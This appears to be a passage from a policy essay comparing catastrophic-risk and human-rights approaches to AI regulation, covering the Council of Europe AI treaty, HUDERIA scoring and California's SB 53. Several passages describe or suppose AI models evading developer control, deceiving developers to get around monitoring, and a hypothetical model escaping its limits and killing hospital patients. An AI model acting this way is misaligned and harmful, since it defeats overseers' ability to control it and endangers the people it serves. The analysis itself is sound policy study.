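The paper finds that the two sides' main factual disagreement is about how likely AI is to escape human control. One side thinks it will eventually be possible to build systems that nobody can control, while the other considers the chance of this negligible for the foreseeable future. That explains much of the quarrel over money and laws. Heavy spending on the risk is a waste if the chance really is negligible, but if it isn't, calling the risk a distraction can sound like objecting to a necessary warning. The two sides agree that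 competition makes companies careless and that most companies don't take responsibility seriously.

Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three texts, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), DAIR and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants technology to advance as fast as possible. In MIRI's text, all of humanity loses, and power eventually passes from the laboratories to the machines. DAIR is concerned with marginalised communities and wants to redistribute power among people. Yet MIRI and DAIR would both refuse some technology that engineers could build, and Andreessen treats that kind of refusal as the enemy. Three texts can't represent three movements, and none of them is by a human rights lawyer, but the comparison shows that the two camps share an opponent.

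Several writers call this opposition a false dichotomy. Ashby, in *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy*, wants governments to deal with AI in nuclear command and bioweapons as well as with biased policing and fake sexual images. She objects that summits of rich countries leave out most of the world, and would prefer the United Nations as a forum. She doesn't say how a regulator should divide a fixed budget between the two kinds of risk, which is what the two camps disagree about.

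Price (2024), a founder of CSER, makes a more developed argument in *Big bang, low bar*. He was answering an editorial in the journal Nature, whose editors had told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He starts from the safety engineering rule that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can ignore it. In 1986, managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make the space shuttle Challenger's seals fail, and the shuttle exploded, killing its crew of seven. Price thinks that with eight billion lives at stake, anyone who wants to set the danger of AI aside needs very strong evidence, and that Nature's editors had nothing like it.

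This is a good reply to people who call catastrophe science fiction, but it is much less useful for setting a standard. Price suggests commercial aviation as a crude guide, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights, but no laboratory can show that its next model has less than a one in ten million chance of causing a catastrophe. Taken literally, the rule would stop frontier development altogether, which is more than the pause letter asked for.

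Price also wants researchers to study short-term and long-term risks together, partly because decisions made now limit later choices. The Future of Life Institute had already begun to address both together. On 25 October 2023, five days before the letter to Sunak, it published an open letter with Encode Justice, a youth campaign group, proposing three US policies to address both "present harms and emerging threats".

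## The Council of Europe's AI treaty

While campaigners and AI researchers argued over priorities in 2023, governments were negotiating a treaty on AI in Strasbourg. The result was the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which is meant to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). It would be the first binding international treaty on AI, but too few governments have ratified it for it to take effect. Nearly everything in it follows the rights-based account. The few traces of the catastrophic risk account are mostly in the explanatory report, the treaty's non-binding commentary.

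### From a conference to a treaty

The treaty goes back to a conference on AI and human rights that the Council of Europe held in February 2019. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) reconstructed the later events from official documents and interviews with seven people, including negotiators, a campaigner and an industry representative. In July 2019 the Committee of Ministers made AI a priority. In September it set up an ad hoc committee, CAHAI, to study whether a legal framework was feasible and what it might contain.

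CAHAI published its feasibility study in December 2020. The committee preferred a new framework convention to a non-binding text or an update of existing treaties. A framework convention sets out general obligations and leaves the details to national law and later agreements. A binding treaty had broad support in a consultation of more than 200 participants the following spring, though some companies and technical experts feared that rigid rules would hold back innovation. CAHAI set out the main elements of the eventual treaty in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT came out.

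A successor committee, the CAI, took over in 2022. Its instructions were to base the treaty on the Council of Europe's own standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to make it "conducive to innovation". The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU's member states, deliberately slowed the talks until it received its own instructions in November 2022, because the EU was still writing its AI Act. Serious negotiations began in spring 2023, around the time of the pause letter, and ended in March 2024. The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024, and governments could sign it from 5 September.

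### Who wrote the text

Eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, joined the Council of Europe's 46 members and the EU in the negotiations, according to the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). Sixty-eight people attended as observers for civil society and industry. Only member states could vote, but Hoxtell's interviewees told him that the United States and the Commission dominated the talks.

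Observers from outside government could attend the plenary meetings, speak there and send in written comments, but governments had restricted the drafting group to states. Officials told Hoxtell that the restriction saved time and that leaks had made it hard to speak frankly. The Commission had at first favoured open drafting, but gave way after some EU countries sided with Britain and the United States.

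The drafting group's papers were confidential, so observers could not share them with their organisations' members for comment. The committee did send observers drafts to comment on, but gave them little time to respond. Campaigners often repeated their comments aloud in the plenary to make sure someone had noted them. Hoxtell considers the arrangement contrary to the committee's terms of reference, which called for meaningful participation by civil society.

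Companies made little use of their seats. Meta, Microsoft and IBM took part, but industry attendance fell considerably after a new draft came out in July 2023. By then it was clear that the treaty would consist of general principles for governments to interpret, with no direct obligations for companies, so industry had little left to ask for.

Campaigners still had more influence in Strasbourg than critics of the AI summit had at Bletchley. The campaigners were in the building, and government officials confirmed to Hoxtell that the campaigners' arguments had changed some of the treaty's wording.

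### One model, five legal positions

Article 1 sets the aim of making "activities within the lifecycle" of AI systems, from design to retirement, fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States would have to apply to AI the human rights they already recognise, with stricter measures where harm is more severe or more probable. The drafters did not intend to create new human rights.

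Article 3 determines which activities count. Take a general-purpose language model that a company trains and then sells to many customers, one of them a welfare agency:

| Situation | Does the treaty apply? |
|---|---|
| The company trains the model and tests it before release | No, unless the tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| The company sells it to private customers | The state must address the risks, but chooses how |
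| A welfare agency, or its contractor, uses it to assess claims | Yes, in full |
| An intelligence service uses it to protect national security | The state does not have to apply the treaty |
| The armed forces use it for national defence | No |

The drafters took the wording of the treaty's defence exclusion from the Council of Europe's 1949 founding statute, which keeps defence out of all the organisation's work.

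The treaty therefore applies most fully to the welfare agency, where a rights violation is likely and a catastrophe is not, and least to the laboratory and the army. However, according to the explanatory report, a system that comes out of exempt research should in principle comply once it is available, including in how the company designed it. A state could therefore examine the design, but only once the model was in use.

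### Seven principles

Articles 7 to 13 contain seven principles: human dignity and individual autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability and responsibility, equality and non-discrimination, privacy and data protection, reliability, and safe innovation. The drafters kept them general so that they would outlast any particular technology. The treaty also lets governments "adopt or maintain" measures, so a country that already has good privacy laws may be able to rely on them.

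The principles differ in how much they require of states. States must take measures "to ensure" transparency, oversight, privacy and accountability for harm to human rights. They only have to take measures "to promote" reliability, and only "as appropriate". The article on safe innovation is weaker still, and only calls on states to enable supervised environments in which developers can test new systems. An engineer worried about models behaving unpredictably would look first to these last two articles, which require the least of governments.

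### What a person could demand

Articles 14 and 15 are for people whom an AI system has harmed. Article 14 requires states to provide accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI, to the extent that their existing international obligations require such remedies. For systems that could significantly affect human rights, authorities must keep records of the system and its use, and give the relevant information to the people affected where appropriate. This information must be enough for them to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed". They must also be able to complain to a competent authority. Under Article 15, people whose rights a system significantly affects are entitled to procedural safeguards such as human review, and states should seek to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system.

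The Dutch government lost the SyRI case largely because it withheld this kind of information, but under the treaty a government in the same position could still avoid disclosing it. An official might argue that the decision to stop a benefit rested on the investigation that followed a SyRI risk report, so the software had not "substantially informed" it. The explanatory report leaves the meaning of that phrase to each state. It also allows exceptions to transparency for public order, security and other important public interests, which might well include catching fraud. A claimant would do better to rely on the right to private life, as the Dutch groups did. That option remains open because, under Article 21, nothing in the treaty may reduce existing rights.

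The treaty creates no new court either. Each state must set up or designate an independent body to oversee compliance at home. A Conference of the Parties, made up of all the states that have ratified, will review how they apply the treaty. States must send it a report within two years of joining. They are to settle disputes with one another by negotiation or other peaceful means. Individuals cannot bring complaints to the conference. The European Court of Human Rights may refer to the treaty when it interprets older rights, and Hoxtell thinks this could become one of the treaty's more useful effects.

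### Assessing risks and considering bans

Article 16 requires states to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating the risks AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must take account of the severity and probability of harm, include monitoring and documentation, and continue throughout a system's life. Where appropriate, they must also require tests before first use and after significant changes. The Council of Europe has published a voluntary assessment method, HUDERIA, to help with this.

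Under the last paragraph of Article 16, a state that considers certain uses of AI incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures". The Council of Europe's website describes this as the possibility of drawing "red lines", which is generous, because each state decides for itself whether a use is incompatible and whether to ban it. A state that assesses whether it needs to ban face recognition in public and decides it doesn't has complied. Unlike the moratoriums that Michelle Bachelet recommended in 2021, Article 16 doesn't put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the technology.

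### The dispute over companies

Much of the negotiation was about whether to write a strict treaty or one that many countries would sign. Germany, France, Spain, several other EU members and the European Commission preferred many signatures. They gave up little, because the EU's AI Act would bind them anyway. Campaign groups wanted strict obligations, and the sharpest disagreement was over private companies.

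Negotiators considered applying the treaty to companies unless a government exempted them (an opt-out), or only if a government chose to extend it to them (an opt-in). A government could reach the same result either way, so the argument was largely about the default and who would have to publicly explain their choice.

The Commission wanted the opt-out. Its officials argued that AI could threaten people's rights whoever used it, and that a treaty for the public sector alone would be too limited. The United States would accept binding rules only for public bodies and their contractors. Congress had passed no general AI law, and the Biden administration could give orders to federal agencies but had little power over private firms. An opt-out would have let the United States exempt its companies, but only openly, in a human rights treaty. Britain, Canada and Japan sided with the United States.

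Hoxtell is broadly right to call the outcome a victory for the opt-in, but the Commission preserved a binding duty. Under Article 3, every state must "address risks and impacts" from private companies and declare how it intends to do so. It can apply the treaty's own obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, voluntary measures can satisfy the duty, so a government could probably comply by persuading companies to sign a code of conduct.

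Campaigners argued that most of the risk to human rights comes from the way private companies design and use AI. AlgorithmWatch, the Berlin group that also criticised longtermism, warned that leaving companies out "would send a dangerous signal". In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova argues that the treaty's treatment of public bodies and companies makes sense only when one considers that it was negotiated within the Council of Europe.

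Catastrophic risk researchers would have had even more reason to object. A welfare office can violate rights with simple software it wrote itself, but private companies build almost all of the most capable models.

### The dispute over national security

On national security the two sides changed places. The United States argued that the treaty should cover it, and the EU could not agree.

The American reasoning was partly strategic. Countries outside Europe could join the treaty, and US officials did not want China to join while using AI for repression in the name of national security. If the treaty covered such uses, a government that wanted to continue them would have to stay out. The officials also thought states that respect human rights should not need the exception.

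The EU's member states regard national security as their own responsibility under the EU's founding treaties. They had already insisted on exempting it from the AI Act. They gave the Commission no authority to negotiate on it in Strasbourg, and the Americans eventually gave in.

Article 3 accordingly lets a state exclude activities that protect its national security interests, "with the understanding that" they respect international law and democratic institutions. The drafters explained that the treaty still covers ordinary police work as long as national security is not at stake, so it applies when police use face recognition to find a burglar. If an intelligence service uses the same technology to look for spies, its government does not have to apply the treaty, but must still respect the right to private life.

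Nobody has defined where national security begins. Francesca Fanucci works for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which took part in the treaty talks. In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, she said the wording of the treaty's principles and obligations was "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that she questioned whether anyone could enforce them effectively.

### What campaigners won and lost

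Hoxtell credits campaign groups with securing the duty in Article 16 to assess effects on human rights, language on environmental assessments in the explanatory report, and the phrase about international law in the national security exemption. The groups lost on the treaty's treatment of companies, on the exemption itself and on explicit bans.

Comparing drafts gives a less favourable picture. The Council of Europe (2023) published a draft on 18 December 2023, with disputed passages in brackets, and several provisions became weaker between then and May:

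| Subject | Draft of December 2023 | Final treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | States must put in place mechanisms for a moratorium or ban | States must assess the need for one |
| How to weigh a risk | Severity, duration and reversibility | Severity and probability |
| Health | States must take measures to preserve it | A mention in the preamble |
| Whistleblowers | States must protect them | No provision |
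| National security | Three of four options exempted activities only "if" they respected international law | An exemption "with the understanding that" they do |

The national security phrase looks like a smaller gain in this light. Campaigners kept the reference to international law, but the wording now assumes compliance instead of making it a condition. The reference also adds little in practice, because states must obey the human rights treaties they have ratified whether or not another treaty mentions them.

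By contrast, one late change strengthened the text. In the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), the version sent to its parliamentary assembly, the measures in Article 16 only "should" take account of severity, monitoring and other factors. The final treaty drops the "should" and makes this mandatory.

Campaigners also wanted the treaty to cover research and development from the earliest stage, with compulsory impact assessments during design. Governments feared that this would stifle innovation, and argued that violations occur when somebody uses a system. Hoxtell describes this as a minor dispute. It would have been the main one for catastrophic risk researchers, who want to know what a model can do before its release. Access Now dismisses these researchers' fears as science fiction, but it asked for much the same coverage that they would have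 needed.

Hoxtell's account supports Access Now's view that national security interests lay behind the exemptions. The role of industry lobbying is less clear from his account, because companies said little in Strasbourg, though they may have said much more in Washington and Brussels. He does not report any negotiator citing the risk of extinction as a reason for weakening the text, so the treaty is poor evidence for the claim that talk of extinction led to people losing protection against present harm.

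### Traces of the catastrophic-risk account

The treaty has no provision on extinction or loss of control. The closest reference is in its explanatory report, which lists the Bletchley Declaration among three political declarations with "elements" that inspired the negotiations. The report does not specify which elements, and the drafters may have meant the passages on human rights rather than those on catastrophic harm. Neither the December 2023 draft, released about six weeks after the Bletchley summit, nor the final treaty has anything on frontier models.

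The explanatory report's comments on risk assessment call the severity, probability, duration and reversibility of a harm "very important". Reversibility is central to the catastrophic-risk account because nobody can compensate the victims of an extinction. But human rights lawyers had their own reasons to include it. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a harm's severity depends partly on whether it can be put right, and a wrongful deportation may be impossible to undo.

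Probability replaced reversibility in the article, and reversibility moved to the commentary, which changes what officials must consider when they compare risks. Suppose an official compares a benefits system that will almost certainly underpay some claimants for a month with a model that has a small chance of permanently destroying a country's civil registry. The two might rank equally on severity and probability alone. Reversibility would count against the model, because the agency can repay the claimants but might never recover the registry. The official may still consider reversibility, but the treaty itself does not require it.

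On human oversight, the treaty's explanatory report says that a system should, where appropriate, have "built-in operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself" and respond to its human operator. The passage explains the safeguards in Article 15, which protect people from unfair automated decisions, though out of context it could come from a paper on loss of control. The preamble to the EU's AI Act contains almost the same words. A program that scores benefit claims can easily meet this requirement, but researchers have not solved the problem of making the most capable models meet it.

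Article 25 may be more useful than any of these passages. It requires states to exchange relevant information, as appropriate, about significant effects of AI on human rights, including risks that "have arisen in research contexts" and in the private sector. This duty applies despite the treaty's exemption for research. If a government learned that a laboratory's unreleased model had helped testers design a pathogen, it could warn the other parties under Article 25, provided it saw the danger as a threat to human rights and was willing to share what it knew.

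It is not clear whether any catastrophic-risk group took part in the negotiations. Hoxtell mentions none, but he names only a few of the 68 observers. If one did take part, it left no visible mark on the treaty's text. The civil society groups he names, such as Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, came to defend human rights and had little sympathy for longtermism.

Even a well-organised safety group would have struggled to get limits on training frontier models into the treaty. The committee's 2022 instructions tied it to the Council of Europe's existing standards, and the drafters wrote that they did not mean to regulate AI technology as such. Such limits would also have conflicted with the exemption for research and met American resistance to rules for companies.

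Governments could still add to the treaty. The preamble provides for "further instruments to address specific issues", and the drafters acknowledged that AI would bring challenges they could not foresee. The Conference of the Parties could therefore consider a supplementary agreement on the most capable models. Amending the treaty itself would be harder, because every party would have to accept the change.

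### Signatures without ratifications

A government that signs a treaty shows that it supports the treaty and may join it, but it is bound only once it has ratified the treaty and the treaty has entered into force. The Framework Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. On 23 October 2026, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU.

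The EU took almost a year to ratify the treaty after the European Commission (2025) proposed doing so in June 2025. The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). National ministers approved ratification on 21 April 2026 in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026). The EU ratified on 15 May at a Committee of Ministers meeting in Chișinău, Moldova, according to CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention*.

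The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from member states. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, so those three will probably have to come from the 15 member states outside the EU that have signed, among them Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Albania signed most recently, on 15 June 2026, according to the Treaty Database. The treaty takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification, so even if four more governments had ratified in December 2026, it could not have taken effect before 1 April 2027.

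Some web pages wrongly report that the treaty is already in force or soon will be. Werner (2024) updated *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* in August 2025 to say that countries including Britain, France and Norway had ratified the treaty and that it would take effect that November, but none of those three has ratified it.

Three signatories have declared how they will handle companies. Norway will apply the treaty's obligations to them, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". The United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, which had pressed for signatories to have this choice, have not yet made a declaration and can wait until they ratify.

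Hoxtell thinks it highly unlikely that the United States will ratify under President Trump. If he is right, the other governments weakened the rules on companies to win over a country that will not be bound by them. They can still partly reverse this, because a state may change its declaration at any time and apply the full treaty to its companies on its own.

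## Two ways to measure the same harm

HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's voluntary assessment method, is meant to help officials make judgements that Article 16 of the treaty leaves open, such as how to compare a wrongly stopped benefit with a death. California's legislators chose a much simpler test for the most capable models, which can give the opposite result from HUDERIA for the same event. The test is whether a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

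### How HUDERIA works

HUDERIA stands for human rights, democracy and the rule of law impact assessment. The committee that negotiated the treaty adopted it on 28 November 2024. According to the Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), it has no legal effect and is not meant as an aid to interpreting the treaty. Governments and companies may use all, part or none of it. The current edition, the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), adds lists of risk factors and examples, but it came out before the questions meant to help a team decide whom to consult had been written.

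The method has four elements, starting with a context-based risk analysis. The team sets out what the system is for and whom it may affect, and looks for conditions that make harm more likely, such as a history of discrimination in the sector. It also asks whether an existing process would solve the problem better than AI. Low-risk systems need no further work, and if the team finds a use incompatible with human rights, it should stop there.

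The next element is stakeholder engagement, in which the team consults people the system may affect, especially those most at risk or with little influence over its design. Team members should also consider what their own education, income and position might cause them to overlook. This element is optional, and the team decides what form it takes.

In the risk and impact assessment, the team works out how each harm could happen, how severe it would be and how likely it is. The last element is a mitigation plan, with a fixed order of preference: avoid the harm, reduce it, restore people to their earlier situation, and compensate them only if nothing else works. The team should also plan how people can obtain a remedy, and repeat the assessment as the system or its surroundings change.

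Under the UN Guiding Principles, the severity of a harm depends on its scale, scope and reversibility. Scale is how serious the harm is for the person who suffers it, so losing a month's housing benefit is worse for a tenant with no savings. Scope is how many people are affected and how long the effects last. Reversibility is how far people can get back to where they were before the harm. The Council of Europe also asks teams to consider exposure, the proportion of a group that suffers the harm. If an error harms 500 of the 600 refugees in a town, their exposure is high, even if 500 is a tiny number nationally.

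### The points system that governments left out

HUDERIA began as a proposal from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, gave each potential harm a preliminary score, which they called a risk index number. A team would add up three figures:

| Component | Points |
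|---|---|
| Gravity | 1 for minor or moderate harm, 2 for serious but temporary harm, 3 for critical and lasting harm, 4 for catastrophic harm, which includes any death |
| People affected | 0.5 for up to 10,000, 1 for up to 100,000, 1.5 for up to 1 million, 2 above that |
| Likelihood | 1 for unlikely, 2 for possible, 3 for likely, 4 for very likely |

Severity combines gravity and people affected. Totals run from 2.5 to 10. A total of 5 or less is low, 5.5 to 6 is moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 is high, and 8 or more is very high.

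Risk analysts usually multiply severity by probability. Leslie and colleagues added the two because they treated each step on their scales as a multiple rather than a fixed amount, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying numbers. This is clearest on the scale for the number of people affected, where each tenfold increase adds half a point, up to a ceiling. That is half as much as one step up in likelihood adds.

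"People affected" means everyone the system would reach if the project grew as planned, whether or not it harms them. The paper mistakenly describes a serious, likely harm from a system that affects up to 10,000 people as high risk. The score is 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5, which the paper's own bands class as moderate.

The adopted HUDERIA method has no point system of its own. It mentions numerical scores and risk matrices as options and leaves the choice to the authorities or the project team. It also considers reversibility from the start, whereas the Turing Institute's score left it to a later stage. Because the method is flexible, two teams can both follow it and still rate the same system differently. But Leslie and colleagues had warned that human rights risks could not be reduced to a quantified cost-benefit analysis, and they meant their score only as a guide to how much consultation and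 follow-up a project needed.

### What California counts as a catastrophe

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Like the EU's rules on systemic risk, it covers only the most capable general-purpose models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that five to eight companies are in this group.

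The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
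- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, as well as information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere.

California's threshold of 50 people is a political choice. The State Assembly's analysis of an earlier draft of the bill gave the threshold as 100 people. New York's law also set its threshold at 100 deaths when the governor signed it in December 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Both figures are tiny by the standards of existential risk research. On Bostrom's grid, an accident that killed 60 people would be a local event.

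A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* argues that governments need such disclosures to track and respond to the dangers of frontier development. None of these duties sets a level of risk at which a developer must withhold a model.

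Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a catastrophe as defined above and any loss of control that kills or injures even one person. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

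New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that New York's amended definition of catastrophic risk matches California's, and the bill text in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same threshold of more than 50 people. The differences are mainly in how the states check on developers:

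| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |

New York dropped audits and whistleblower protection during negotiations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). It did create an oversight office within its Department of Financial Services (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the Illinois audit a first. The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks* describes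 the Illinois bill as setting a 72-hour deadline.

### Three invented harms

Suppose that frontier models cause the following harms:

- **Benefit cuts.** A welfare agency that serves 600,000 people uses a model to check claims. Because of an error, it wrongly stops payments to 30,000 families, and each loses $2,000.
- **A single disaster.** A hospital group with 600,000 patients lets a model control its drug pumps. One night the model evades the limits its operators have set, and 60 patients die.
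- **Separate deaths.** The model evades its limits in the same hospitals on 60 different nights over a year, and one patient dies each time.

Suppose also that assessors rated each harm likely before the system went into use. The benefit cuts are serious but temporary, so they get 2 points for gravity, while the deaths get 4.

| Harm | Turing Institute score | California's definition of catastrophic risk |
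|---|---|---|
| Benefit cuts | 2 + 1.5 + 3 = 6.5, high | Not met: 30,000 × $2,000 = $60 million, or 6% of the threshold |
| Single disaster | 4 + 1.5 + 3 = 8.5, very high | Met: 60 deaths in one incident, and the model evaded control |
| Separate deaths | 4 + 1.5 + 3 = 8.5, very high | Not met: one death in each of 60 incidents |

The benefit cuts would not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53. Each family would have to lose more than $33,333 for the total to exceed the law's $1 billion threshold. Even then, they would not qualify, because a model that miscalculates has not helped to make a weapon, committed anything like a crime or escaped anyone's control. Under the Turing Institute's proposal, a score of 6.5 would have led the agency to consult experts and the people affected about whether the risk was tolerable.

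Both methods count the single disaster, but it would not meet California's definition if the facts were slightly different. Fifty deaths would not be enough. Even 600 deaths probably would not qualify if the model had confused two drugs while trying to follow its instructions, because an honest mistake is not murder or assault.

The two methods differ most on the separate deaths. The points score is the same as for the single disaster. In California, the developer would not have to treat these deaths as a catastrophic risk in its framework, because no single incident comes close to 50 victims. It would still have to report each death afterwards, since the model was out of control, and regulators would probably act well before the sixtieth report. If the deaths came from honest mistakes instead, SB 53 would not require any reports. The law doesn't define "incident", so a lawyer might argue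 that one faulty update behind all 60 deaths made them a single incident.

The points score has a different gap, since it does not count victims. The hospital system would get 8.5 whether it killed one patient or 6,000, because any death earns the maximum for gravity and the figure for people affected measures the system's reach rather than the number of deaths. If assessors thought human extinction unlikely, it would get 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. The benefit cuts would score higher, at 7.5, if assessors thought them very likely rather than likely.

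A catastrophic risk researcher would find that ranking absurd. But the proposal also used a separate questionnaire to identify dangers grave enough to call for preventive measures whatever their total score, and teams were to consult experts whenever an unlikely harm scored high.

A team using the adopted HUDERIA would describe the benefit cuts as broad in scope and mostly reversible, and the deaths as irreversible and of the gravest scale. The team would probably notice the separate deaths, because the method covers cumulative effects. But HUDERIA has no rule for ranking a grave harm to a few people against a lesser harm to many, only an instruction to consider both.

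### Adding people up

The two methods produce such different numbers partly because they add up harm differently. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) explains why lawyers resist combining all the rights a system affects into one score. A lender whose software discriminates against women cannot make up for it by protecting their data unusually well. Each right needs its own assessment, and any balancing between conflicting rights comes afterwards.

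In a sample report extract from the Turing Institute's proposal, five harms score 6, 5, 5, 7 and 6. The team sets its level of precaution by the highest score, 7, rather than the total, 29.

The two approaches also treat the number of people harmed differently. For a human rights lawyer, each of the 30,000 families has its own complete claim, and would have one even if the other 29,999 had been paid correctly. The number of families affects how urgently the agency should act, but not whether it has wronged any of them. A simple expected-value calculation counts each death equally, so 60 deaths are 60 times as bad as one, however they are spread over the year.

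California's threshold follows neither approach. It excludes incidents with 50 or fewer victims and treats all larger ones the same, whether they have 51 victims or five million. The best defence of it is that a large single incident is a warning. A model that can escape control and kill 60 people in one night might be able to kill 60,000, while a series of small accidents gives people time to find the fault. Legislators also needed a line that a company's lawyers could apply. But 60 separate escapes from control would be a warning too, and SB 53 sensibly makes developers report them.

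A threshold set at a fixed number of victims also works badly for small groups. An incident that killed every member of a community of 40 people would fall below California's threshold for deaths, but under HUDERIA it would count as the highest possible exposure.

### Discounting by probability

Leslie and colleagues used probability to decide how closely a team should examine a system. In the detailed assessment that followed, they put severity first and gave probability a secondary role or none, based on guidance about the Guiding Principles. The governments that adopted HUDERIA gave probability a larger role. A team choosing which harm to tackle first should now weigh "the relative probability and severity" of each, in line with the treaty.

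The choice matters even when two risks have the same expected number of deaths. Suppose one system shared by 60 hospitals has a 1% chance of an accident that kills 60 people, while another 60 hospitals run separate systems, each with an independent 1% chance of an accident that kills one person. The expected number of deaths is 0.6 in both cases, but the chance that anybody dies is 1% with the shared system and about 45% with the separate ones (1 − 0.99⁶⁰).

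If both groups of hospitals reach 600,000 patients, the shared system scores 4 + 1.5 + 1 = 6.5 under the Turing Institute's proposal. The separate systems score 7.5, because a death is rated possible rather than unlikely. Under California's law the order is reversed, because only the shared system could kill more than 50 people at once.

Using probability to set priorities is less controversial than using it to decide what is allowed. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* accepts measures that make a violation less likely, but not measures that only make it milder, because relying on the latter would mean accepting some harm to the right. It cites the legal scholars Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave, who argue that data processing that would clearly violate fundamental rights cannot lawfully go ahead, and that risk assessment is only for borderline cases.

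*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) is more permissive. It proposes a balancing test in which a system may be suitable if its benefits significantly outweigh the possible harm. Under HUDERIA, a team asks both whether the benefits outweigh the risks and whether the use is incompatible with human rights. If the welfare agency's model saved $200 million in fraud while costing the families $60 million, it might pass the first test and still fail the second.

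The stricter view is more convincing in the families' case, because the agency knows its system will wrong some of them and could pay for better checks. It is much harder to apply to a frontier model with a very small chance of causing a disaster, because, like Price's aviation standard, it would rule out the model altogether.

SB 53 doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as "material", and it leaves each large developer to define its own thresholds for deciding when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Two companies could therefore test equally dangerous models, reach different conclusions and both comply with the law.

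### Who can dispute the result

HUDERIA gives the people affected a chance to object before a system goes into use. A claimant could tell the welfare agency that two months without rent money means eviction, and the team might then rate the harm as lasting rather than temporary. That would raise the score for the benefit cuts from 6.5 to 7.5 on the Turing Institute's scale. But the method is not binding, so the agency can skip the consultation or ignore what it hears.

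SB 53 is binding, but patients and benefit claimants have no part in the assessment. A nurse who suspected that the drug pumps were out of control could report it to the Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from developers, but it does not have to review hers. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the public will see only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027.

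The state can object if a developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. It has much less basis to object if the developer honestly publishes a framework that tolerates too much danger. Auditors in Illinois will check whether developers have complied with the law, not whether their thresholds are safe. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, so the families of the 60 patients could not use it to sue.

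## The EU AI Act and its code for the most capable models

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, combines the two accounts in one binding law. It bans some uses of AI and makes public bodies assess how others may affect people's rights. It also makes the developers of the most capable models look for large-scale dangers, much as California does. The EU will apply the Council of Europe's treaty to companies through the same law. In 2025 the two halves of the Act came into conflict over whether a company must also test its model for discrimination if it has to test whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon.

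### Product safety with rights attached

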